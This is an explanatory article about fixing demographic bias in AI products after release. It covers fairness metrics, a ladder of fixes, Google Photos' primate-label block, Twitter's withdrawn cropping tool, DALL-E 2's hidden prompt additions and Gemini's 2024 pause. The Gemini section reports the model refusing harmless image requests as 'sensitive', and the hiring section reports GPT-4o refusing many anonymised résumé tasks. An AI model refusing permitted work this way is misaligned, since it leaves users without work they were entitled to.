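# Correcting demographic bias in AI products after release

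## What demographic bias is, and how a released product can be changed

Demographic bias in an AI product is a systematic difference in its errors or outcomes between groups defined by race, sex, age or a similar trait. Examples include a face search that misidentifies Black people more often than others and a hiring tool that recommends a smaller share of women than of equally qualified men. Companies and public bodies often learn of such differences only once people are using the product. Bano and Zowghi (2026), of the Australian science agency CSIRO, reviewed reported AI incidents by hand and found that almost half involved a diversity or inclusion issue, most prominently discrimination by race, gender and age. This figure depends on which incidents people notice and report, so it does not measure how often AI products go wrong.

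The organisation that makes the system (the vendor) and the organisation that uses it on people (the deployer) can both respond to bias. A post-deployment fix is any change either of them makes after release to reduce bias, whether to the product or to how people use it.

### Error rates and selection rates

Tests for bias compare groups on errors or on outcomes. The false positive rate is the share of people a system flags among those it should leave alone. The false negative rate is the share it misses among those it should flag. Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answer for each person, and often nobody does. For example, an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, so calculating it only requires counting members and outcomes. US employment guidelines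 treat a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) notes that fairness researchers now apply this "four-fifths rule" far outside employment.

Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that a firm could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, and still accept the same percentage of each. They propose testing instead whether people who merit a favourable outcome receive it at the same rate in each group.

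Averages over large groups can hide a bias too. Suppose a system wrongly flags 6% of Black women and 6% of white men, but 2% of Black men and 2% of white women. If the four subgroups are of equal size, the rate is 4% for women, men, Black people and white people, so comparing rates by race and by sex separately would miss the bias.

### One threshold, two groups

A face matcher gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. If an agency searches a database for 1,000 people from each of two groups, and none of the 2,000 is in it, every match is a false positive.

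| | Wrongly flagged, group A | Wrongly flagged, group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 40 | 4 | 36 per 1,000 | 10 |
| Higher threshold | 4 | 0 | 4 per 1,000 | undefined |

At the higher threshold, 36 fewer people in group A are falsely matched, and the difference between the groups shrinks to a ninth of what it was. The ratio is undefined, because group B has no false matches to divide by. If a larger test of 10,000 people per group at the higher threshold found 40 false matches in group A and one in group B, the ratio would be 40, four times the original. When both rates fall, the ratio rises if the lower rate falls by a larger proportion.

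Public health statisticians know that a gap between two groups can shrink in absolute terms while growing in relative terms. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant mortality in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the excess of the Black rate over the white rate fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but rose from 64% to 107% of the white rate. Moonesinghe and Beckles advise analysts to consider both measures.

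In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) prefers ratios where errors are rare, because a tiny difference can mean that one group bears many times the risk. But a few cases can greatly change a ratio of two rates near zero, so Than sets a floor for the divisor. With a floor of one per 1,000, the ratio in the table falls from 10 to 4, and the same change of threshold now looks like an improvement on both measures. The choice of floor can therefore affect the conclusion. Biometric testers have not settled on one measure. Slides on a draft international standard, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022), define the gap between two groups as both a difference and a ratio. The ISO (2024) standard on the subject sets requirements for estimating and reporting such gaps.

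The table also doesn't show that the matcher will now miss some people who are in the database, perhaps more often in one group, because their scores fall below the higher threshold. As the threshold rose in the tests of *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), the gap in false positive rates approached zero while the gap in false negative rates approached its maximum. An agency that tests only with people absent from the database would not detect the growing gap in false negative rates.

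### Why the measures conflict

Even a well-made risk score generally cannot meet every standard of fairness at once. A score is calibrated if, in each group, it matches the share of people who turn out to be positive cases, so that about 60% of those who score 60% are positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can also give both groups' positive cases the same average score, and both groups' negative cases the same average score, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The base rate, p, is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions: FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates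 and PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives. If PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in both groups, the false positive rate is 0.4 × p/(1 − p). In the Florida data that Chouldechova used to study COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

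A gap in error rates therefore does not by itself reveal a fault. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group may have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, which is discrimination, or because it has a higher base rate. The base-rate explanation is only as reliable as the data behind it, though, and rearrest records depend on policing as well as crime. It also does not apply to the face matcher. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of face recognition test results, false positive gaps arise when an algorithm gives one group higher or lower similarity scores than another. The same score then carries different odds of a true match for each group, so calibration generally fails along with error balance, and a better model can improve both.

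### Where the bias comes from

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two imaginary engineers. The first has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds more photographs of women to the training data, and the gap narrows. The second has a model that rates job candidates and underrates women. He also adds more records of women, but this doesn't help, because the model learns from scores given by human assessors, and the scores in the new records reflect the same prejudice as those in the old ones.

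The smile detector suffered from unrepresentative data. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, took about 45% of its images from the United States and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it recognise categories such as "bridegroom" less well in pictures from India and Pakistan. Sampling in proportion to population only partly solves the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies 5% of the examples, and the model is likely to be less reliable for it. Than proves more generally that no learning method can guarantee low disparity for every possible task from a finite sample, however clean.

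A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and the job model used a poor one. Arrests are a proxy for crime, and a worse one in neighbourhoods where police patrol more. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they record more of that group's mistakes, and can then use the record to justify watching the group even more closely. After a product is released, this kind of feedback can widen a gap between groups even if the code doesn't change.

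Bias can also arise when a system is used in a setting it was not designed for. For example, courts have used tools that predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences, which is a different question from whether someone will reoffend. The physical setting can also cause bias. According to NIST, face recognition can miss matches when dark-skinned people are poorly lit or when cameras are not adjusted for very tall or very short people.

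Accurate data can still produce results that people object to. Women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether image search results for "CEO" should match that figure, a question that measurement cannot settle. Google had already changed its results to show more women.

### The fixes, from shallow to deep

The table is ordered from changes that don't alter the model to changes in what it learns. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for a product that runs on the vendor's own servers. Proper testing can take longer than the change itself.

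| Fix | What it alters | Speed | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the product | Ends its decisions | Hours | The need it met, and any bias in its replacement |
| Restrict its use | Who may use it, or for what | Days | Errors in the permitted uses |
| Block an output | One label, word or type of answer | Hours to days | The underlying confusion, and related outputs |
| Add an instruction | The text that reaches the model with each request | Hours to days | What the model has learned |
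| Move a threshold | Which scores lead to action | Hours to days | The scores themselves |
| Add human review | Who makes the final decision | Weeks | The score the reviewer sees, and cases the system missed |
| Retrain | The model's learned parameters | Weeks to months | A faulty target, if the labels stay the same |
| Change what is predicted | The target | Months or more | How people act on the prediction |

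Withdrawal, restriction and blocking are the emergency measures. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a similar range for catastrophic risks, from limits on particular users to full shutdown. Its main condition, that the vendor must still control access, also applies to bias. The vendor cannot enforce any of these measures on a model that people have already downloaded. Customers may also depend on the product, so a shutdown needs a fallback. Blocking disrupts users least, as when Google removed a single photo label, but it does not make the underlying model any better at telling things apart.

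An instruction fix is text that a company adds to a model's input to change its behaviour without retraining. It costs little, but the evidence from hiring is discouraging. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in the race or sex implied by the name, along with one of four warnings against bias. The warnings worked in simple test prompts. When the researchers added a real company's name and culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found a preference for female names of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. An instruction to disregard name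 and gender made no significant difference, though they tried only one wording and a better one may exist. One explanation they cite is that vendors' training against bias went too far. The preference would then be an overcorrection, which is a fix that produces a new error in the opposite direction.

Deleting the names worked far better in the same experiment and removed nearly all of the effect, although one model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests with names removed. Deleting names works only when nothing else indicates the person's demographic group. Karvonen and Marks found that models also became biased when an anonymous résumé mentioned a historically Black college.

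A threshold can be changed for everyone, as in the face-matching example, or set separately for each group. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose group thresholds that equalise error rates without changing the model. The method requires past outcomes by group to set the thresholds, and the deployer must know each person's group when it makes a decision, which it may not. The law may also forbid using the method in hiring. Narla applied one such method to models for lending, criminal justice, health care and other fields. It narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap was large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where the groups were already nearly equal. In the other five large-gap cases, the method narrowed the gap once Narla excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data not used to train the model, so careless fitting accounts for much of the risk.

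Human review can be added to a product, but its effectiveness depends on the reviewer's willingness to disagree with the machine. Suresh and Guttag warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can correct false positives but not false negatives. The conflict between fairness measures also applies to human judgement, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds for risk estimates from any source.

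Retraining changes the model itself, and it suits the smile detector's problem of having too few examples of some group. A newer option, between giving an instruction and retraining, is to adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's internal activity over inputs that suggested one group, did the same for the other, and took the difference as the direction in which the model represents race or sex. They then shifted the running model's activity along that direction to the neutral midpoint. Gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%, and most models lost only a little general ability. This method requires access to the model's internals.

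When the bias comes from the target, as with the job ratings, more data of the same kind will not help, and the vendor has to predict something else. One health-care vendor's score, for example, predicted cost instead of illness. Vendors also have to check the new target for bias. Doctors more often miss conditions in women when the main symptom is pain that the patient reports, so recorded diagnoses can understate women's illness even if they seem a better measure of illness than cost.

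Changing the model is therefore not always the right fix. Retraining does not correct poor lighting in the room where a product is used, and if the problem is that courts use a score for sentencing, the direct remedy is to restrict that use.

### A vendor's fix and its adoption

A vendor can complete a correction that changes nothing for most of the people affected. If the product runs on the vendor's own servers, an update can reach every customer at once. But deployers who install the software themselves may keep running the old version for years. Deployers also often set the decision threshold, and the vendor can only advise them on it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that vendors write the right to make corrections into their contracts before anything goes wrong.

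A deployer that rents access to a language model can rewrite its instructions or strip out names, but it cannot retrain the model. Narla notes that vendors retrain on their own schedule. An update may also undo a deployer's adjustments, because thresholds that suited the old scores may not suit the new ones. Bano and Zowghi recommend that organisations adopting AI make someone accountable for reviewing risks, monitoring live systems and responding to incidents.

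### Correction and redress

Every fix in the table changes only the decisions made after it. In the face-matching example, the agency had wrongly flagged 44 people before it raised the threshold. If it kept the scores, it could apply the new threshold to the old searches and clear 40 of those people. Someone would need to check the other four matches by hand, and neither step would undo any time already spent in custody.

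Redress means finding the people harmed by past errors, telling them, reopening the decisions and compensating them for what can't be reversed. Engineers can correct a model by retraining it without knowing whom it misjudged, but redress requires records of each decision, which the deployer usually holds rather than the vendor. Leaving past errors on file can also undermine the correction, because a wrongful rejection or arrest can become a training example for the next version of the model.

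## Photo products: Google's blocked label and Twitter's withdrawn cropping tool

Google and Twitter each responded to racial bias in a photo product by removing part of it. In 2015 Google stopped its photo app from using one label. In 2021 Twitter withdrew most of a tool that cropped pictures automatically, and let people decide how their own pictures would look. Removal was practical partly because neither product was used to decide anyone's job, health or liberty.

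### Google Photos and the gorilla label

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. The app labels what it detects in each picture, so people can search for "dog" or "bridge" without tagging photos themselves. At the end of June, the software developer Jacky Alciné tweeted that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Racist hierarchies had long placed Africans close to apes, as *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) recounts, so this label was far more insulting than most mistakes. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, apologised on Twitter and announced that the team had removed the label, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*. Google also promised longer-term fixes.

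In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023), two former Google employees said the error happened because the company had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the feature before release. If they are right, the model had the same problem as the smile detector that missed women's smiles, and the direct remedy was to retrain it with better data. Google says it did diversify its images, but it also kept the block.

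Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of the app on a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. It also found baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys as long as the search left out the word "monkey". This pattern suggested that Google was blocking specific words, and a company spokesperson confirmed that it was blocking the four that had returned nothing.

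Five years later, The New York Times ran similar searches on 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It also no longer found baboons or orangutans, so the block had apparently expanded. A Google spokesman said the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

Apple Photos behaved much like Google Photos. It found other animals but not most primates, and a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs, primates that look much less like people. Apple declined to comment, so the evidence that it blocked the labels deliberately is this pattern of results. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals.

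Evidence about Google Photos today is weaker. An undated exhibit text, Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, describes the block as still in place nearly a decade after the incident. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that the app's newer search, built on Google's Gemini model, often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. That could be a remnant of the block, or the search could simply be poor, since users also complain about other easy searches. Google still seems to block some words. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user found that "weed" and "cannabis" returned nothing, even in the older search that doesn't use Gemini, while "hemp" brought up the pictures.

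### What the block fixes, and what it costs

Blocking the label "gorilla" guarantees that the app will not display that word beside a photo of a person, which retraining the model cannot guarantee. But the model may still confuse people with animals whose names the company has not blocked.

The photographer William Damien describes an error of this kind in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025). When Damien searched an iPhone for "dog", Apple Photos included a black-and-white portrait of Damien's late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana who had lived past 100. The app offered no way to report the mistake, so the portrait would appear in every search for dogs unless Damien deleted it. One picture can't show how often this happens, but it does show a limit of blocking labels, since blocking "dog" would annoy many of Apple's customers.

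*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes a test of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released that year. The developers had CLIP classify photos of people using a list of labels that included "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan". CLIP gave one of these four labels to about 14% of the images of Black people and to under 8% of the images of every other racial group. It was also especially likely to give people under 20 an animal label or a crime-related one. Adding the label "child" to the list drastically reduced those errors. A model that has to choose from a list picks the best option available, so adding a suitable label can prevent an offensive choice. Deleting a label can cause one, because the model then picks the next-best option, which after "gorilla" may be "chimpanzee".

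Blocking a label in one product also does not prevent similar errors in the company's other products. Years after the incident, a Nest home-security camera that Google was testing internally mistook some Black people for animals, according to a former employee who spoke to The New York Times. Google fixed the problem before customers had the camera.

Blocking the label is a small inconvenience for most users. Someone who wants their gorilla pictures has to scroll or try a search like "zoo", which may not find them. An iPhone owner complained in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019) that "monkey" found nothing, while "animals" brought up the monkeys along with everything else. Less obviously, outsiders can no longer check whether the model has improved, so Google may have solved the underlying problem years ago without users being able to tell.

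### Why a company might keep the block

New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) called the block a shoddy workaround. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she supported blocking the label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need to label a gorilla, and that the benefit doesn't justify the harm of getting it wrong.

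The size of Google Photos, which has over 1.5 billion monthly users, strengthens this argument. If each user added ten photos of people a month, and an improved model mislabeled only one person in a billion as a gorilla, the app would still produce about 15 such labels a month. To be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, Google would have to check about three billion photos of people and find no mistakes.

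Researchers' usual measures are not designed for errors this rare. For example, *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) counts a prediction as harmful only if most of the model's top five labels are harmful. That may be a sensible way to compare models, but it would miss a single "gorilla" among the five labels, which is enough to cause offence.

A new mistake would also damage a company's reputation because it would make headlines, while few people complain that the gorilla label is missing. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now tell primates from people but did not want to take the risk. When The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, Lens did not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas. This suggests that Google's software can recognise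 a gorilla, but it doesn't show that the software never mistakes a person for one. Progress in AI doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* reports that the dehumanisation of Black people in image models got worse as the models and their datasets grew.

The case for blocking the label is therefore strong as long as users have so little use for it. Google could instead set a higher confidence threshold for primate labels alone, so that users could find their clearest pictures of gorillas. That would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

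### How Twitter's tool chose what to show

From 2018, Twitter's tool cropped photos in people's timelines to a uniform size so that more tweets fit on the screen. It relied on a model of saliency, which is how strongly each part of an image tends to draw people's gaze. Twitter trained the model on public eye-tracking recordings of people looking at pictures. The model scored a grid of points across each new photo, and the tool cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point. If two people in a photo were too far apart to fit in the preview, the crop left one of them out.

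On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the tool favoured Madland's face over a Black colleague's. By the following Monday users were testing it with faces of different races, sexes and ages, and some of their tweets drew hundreds of thousands of likes, as Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) recounts. The preview of one image combining portraits of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell showed McConnell, according to WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern*. People tend to share the most striking results, so viral examples could not establish a pattern. One user ran a more careful test with 92 pairs of faces, but that was still a small sample.

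Twitter replied on 1 October with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It said it had tested the tool before release by combining two faces in one image and recording which face held the highest-scoring point. It compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and male faces with female ones, using 200 trials for each comparison. Twitter said it had found no racial or gender bias, but conceded that it should have published the test.

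That test was too small to be reassuring. With 200 trials, chance can move the result about seven percentage points either side of an even split. If the tool chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of this size would detect the preference only about one time in five. The test also compared race and sex separately, so it could not show how the tool treated Black women.

### The 2021 study

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test on a larger scale for the company. They collected celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database, in four subgroups: 621 of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. For each of the six pairings, they drew a random photo from each subgroup, placed the two side by side and recorded which photo contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing. An unbiased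 tool would choose each subgroup in a pairing about half the time.

Twitter's cropping tool chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time. Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, which accounts for the random pairing of images but not the choice of celebrities. Only 213 white women were available, so each appeared about 47 times in each comparison with another group.

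An independent audit, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, found larger gaps. It used faces photographed under controlled conditions and arranged them in tall images like the one of Obama and McConnell, with 500 images per pairing.

| Pairing | White person chosen, Yee and colleagues | White person chosen, Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black men | 52% | 59% |
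| White and Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White women and Black men | 64% | 90% |

Neither set of figures is a stable measure of the tool's bias. Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing the image's shape, lighting or background could transform the results, allowing someone to reach almost any conclusion they wanted. The user who ran 92 trials used the same collection of faces, on a plain white background, and found a preference for Black faces. The tests show that the tool could strongly favour one group, but which group it favoured, and by how much, depended on details that no user would think about.

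To look for causes, Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and then compared the scores. The preference for white men over Black men reversed, while the preference for women remained, so the racial preference depended partly on the combined image. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Yee and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but call it speculative. They did not study whether the eye-tracking data was biased.

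They also identified a problem they call argmax bias in the rule for choosing the crop. The tool always used the highest score, so a tiny difference between two faces decided which one the preview showed. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.50, the preview would show the first every time anyone posted that photo. If the photo was popular, millions of people could see the same crop.

Users had also complained that the tool cropped pictures to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues examined 100 images of each sex and found at most three per group in which the crop missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues tested 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, with company logos in the background, and found body-focused crops in 138, or 41%. They chose photos similar to those users had complained about, so 41% is not a rate for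 all photos of women. But logos and shirt numbers caused many of the bad crops in both studies, and an average over ordinary portraits did not show how often the tool failed when they were present. Even when a logo or number was the cause, the woman pictured still saw a crop that showed her body without her head.

### Why Twitter withdrew the tool

Yee and colleagues considered several fixes. The tool could choose a point at random, favouring those with higher scores, but then the same photo might be cropped differently each time. It could average the high-scoring points, but with a person on each side of a photo the crop might centre on the gap between them. People could pick the focus themselves, which would take effort with every photo. Showing the whole picture would need no model, but very long or wide images would shrink until they were hard to read.

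They recommended removing saliency-based cropping mainly because the meaning of a crop depends on context, rather than because of the size of the gaps. Choosing each group equally often would therefore not make the crops acceptable. Cutting a Black person out of a photo of two software engineers is different from cutting them out of a photo of two criminals, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Automatic cropping also took the choice away from the person who posted the photo. Twitter accepted in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that cropping is "a decision best made by people".

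In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard-shaped photos in full to everyone using its mobile apps, with an accurate preview before posting. The withdrawal of the cropping tool was still incomplete in September, when a spokesperson told Tech Brew that the company was still working on its website and on reducing its dependence on the model.

### The bias bounty

Twitter then invited outsiders to look for harms its own study had missed. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, anyone could examine the cropping code and submit an assessment for a cash prize. The company borrowed the idea from bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws.

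Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won the bounty challenge by showing that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that the tool rarely focused on people with white hair or people in wheelchairs, that it preferred lighter-skinned emojis, and that it was more likely to show English text than Arabic script in memes. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* found in a test for class bias that the algorithm favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms. Within a week, outsiders had found biases involving age, weight, disability and language, which the company's study had not covered. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* concludes that the model had often learned its biases from the eye-tracking data. Other companies can use the same public data, so the findings could matter beyond Twitter.

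AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that the competition's five winners shared only $7,000, and that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm to scrutiny rather than the one that orders the timeline. The scoring gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, told Tech Brew that this discouraged work on harms to small groups such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

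### When removal is cheap

Google's block took effect almost at once and dealt with the reported error. Twitter's change took eight months but also covered errors that nobody had yet reported or measured, because the model can't cut someone out for being old or using a wheelchair when the app shows the whole photo. Google would have to find each offensive mislabeling and block it separately. Twitter also published its code and results, while Google confirmed the extent of its block only when reporters asked.

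Removal was easy in both cases because users lost little. Twitter's users could see the whole photo, which many of them preferred, and Google's users could still scroll through their pictures. Customers lost more when companies left the facial recognition market, or when Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, because they had to find another supplier or do without.

Removal can also be unsafe. If a hospital withdraws a biased score used to select patients for extra care, the staff still have to choose those patients, and their judgement may be no fairer. If a driverless car fails to recognise some pedestrians, its maker has to improve the recognition or take the car off the road, because deleting the label "pedestrian" wouldn't solve the problem.

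## Image generators: added diversity instructions and Google's pause of Gemini

Image generators draw pictures from a written request, called a prompt. A prompt for "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex or race, but the generator still has to draw somebody. The companies that make these products therefore couldn't just remove the feature at fault, as Google had by blocking a label and Twitter had by showing photos uncropped. OpenAI and Google instead tried to vary the people their generators drew. In February 2024, Google's attempt failed so publicly that the company stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people.

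### Why a neutral prompt gives a skewed result

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so its pictures of a "doctor" depend on which training pictures have that word in their captions. Those pictures may show a smaller share of women than the profession has, and the company can widen the gap when it prepares the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 generator, created or amplified bias. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, filters for sexual and violent images removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures of chief executives show women. A filter that removes 20% of the women's pictures and 5% of the men's leaves 240 women among 905 pictures, so women's share falls from 30% to 27%. OpenAI loosened its broadest filters for DALL-E 3, partly for this reason.

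Generators can also exaggerate the majority in their data. Many have a setting called guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. If most training pictures of engineers show men, a picture of a man matches the prompt "engineer" more closely, so stronger guidance can produce more men. A generator that always drew the most likely person would turn a 60% majority into 100%, much as Twitter's tool always cropped around the highest score.

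Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared how often four versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, depicted men and women. They made 8,000 images from five neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations, and used face-analysis software to classify each person as a man or a woman. Women hold 48% of science jobs in the United States, but they appeared in only 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the version. The official category ranges from physicists (about 20% women) to psychologists (about 75%), but every version showed a smaller share of women than physics has. Across all occupations, the share of images showing men rose from 77% in each of the first two versions to 81% in the third, then fell to 70% in the fourth.

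### The words OpenAI added to DALL-E 2

OpenAI gave a limited group access to DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and early users flagged biased images. On 18 July, the company announced a new technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It would make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level" but did not explain what the technique was.

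The company also reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not give the number of users or the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The measure also could not detect overcorrection, because a racially mixed set of medieval popes would have counted as a success.

Users worked out the method almost at once. On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". If OpenAI was adding words to the end of prompts, the generator would probably treat them as the text of the sign. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard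 Zhang of Adobe Research. In one, he asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of "a text sign that says", and DALL-E 2 produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Generators at the time rarely produced readable words that weren't in the prompt, so these results were strong evidence that OpenAI was adding the words.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the company told DALL-E 2 to add a particular race and gender, chosen "with weights based on the world's population". Offert and Phan object that this instruction "did not fix the model but the user", though they accept that the pictures became more varied.

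Hiding the added words from users is harder to defend, because someone who gets an unexpected picture cannot tell whether the model or the added words caused it, and cannot remove the words. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* argues that hidden changes to prompts exercise power over well-meaning users and make these systems harder to regulate. Leaving prompts alone also has a drawback, because each user then has to notice the bias, care about it and pay for further attempts.

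### Gemini's historical errors and refusals

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. On 20 February a user of X posted the four pictures Gemini had produced for "a 1943 German soldier". SpaceDaily reported that one soldier was white, one was Black and two were women of colour. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Gemini also drew the US Founding Fathers as people of colour.

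Other complaints were about pictures of present-day people. 9to5Google reported that requests for Australian, American, British and German women all produced women with darker skin. Google's Jack Krawczyk pointed out that such pictures are not incorrect. That is true of each picture, since many British women have dark skin, but it doesn't explain why all four requests produced the same result. Gemini also refused some requests. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes Gemini rejecting a request for a picture of a white person on the grounds that it "reinforces harmful stereotypes".

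Google first admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark" on historical pictures, and on 22 February it paused all generation of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which led to the historically false pictures. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

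Raghavan did not say whether Google added words to users' prompts, as OpenAI had. Know Your Meme reproduces a user's screenshot that suggests it did. In the screenshot, Gemini declines to draw the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor but offers a description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user had mentioned none. Chatbots do make things up, so one screenshot does not prove that Google added the words.

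After a six-month pause, Google announced in *New in Gemini* in August 2024 that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers and in English. Google ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It said it had improved its test sets and had people try to provoke failures, but it published no figures on diversity or historical accuracy with the announcement. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some free users gained access in early 2025.

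### Why an instruction that ignores context overcorrects

OpenAI's rule depended on whether a prompt specified race or gender. Neither "a doctor" nor "a pope" does, but a doctor can be of any race or gender, whereas every pope has been a man. An instruction to make half of all people women when the prompt doesn't specify gender would therefore make half the popes women.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that lowers an image generator's precision score when it shows groups that don't belong and its recall score when it leaves out groups that do. The test has 20 open prompts such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "samurai". A generator that draws both male and female popes gets 50% precision and 100% recall on gender. One that draws only male farmers gets 100% precision and 50% recall.

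Most generators had high precision but low recall, so their usual fault was too little variety. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but more often added people who did not fit the prompt. The researchers then tried several fixes on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering pictures towards a random gender and race lowered precision. The best results on both measures came from having a language model work out which groups suited each prompt and then rewrite the prompt. The answer key is debatable, though, because it lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that imply a race.

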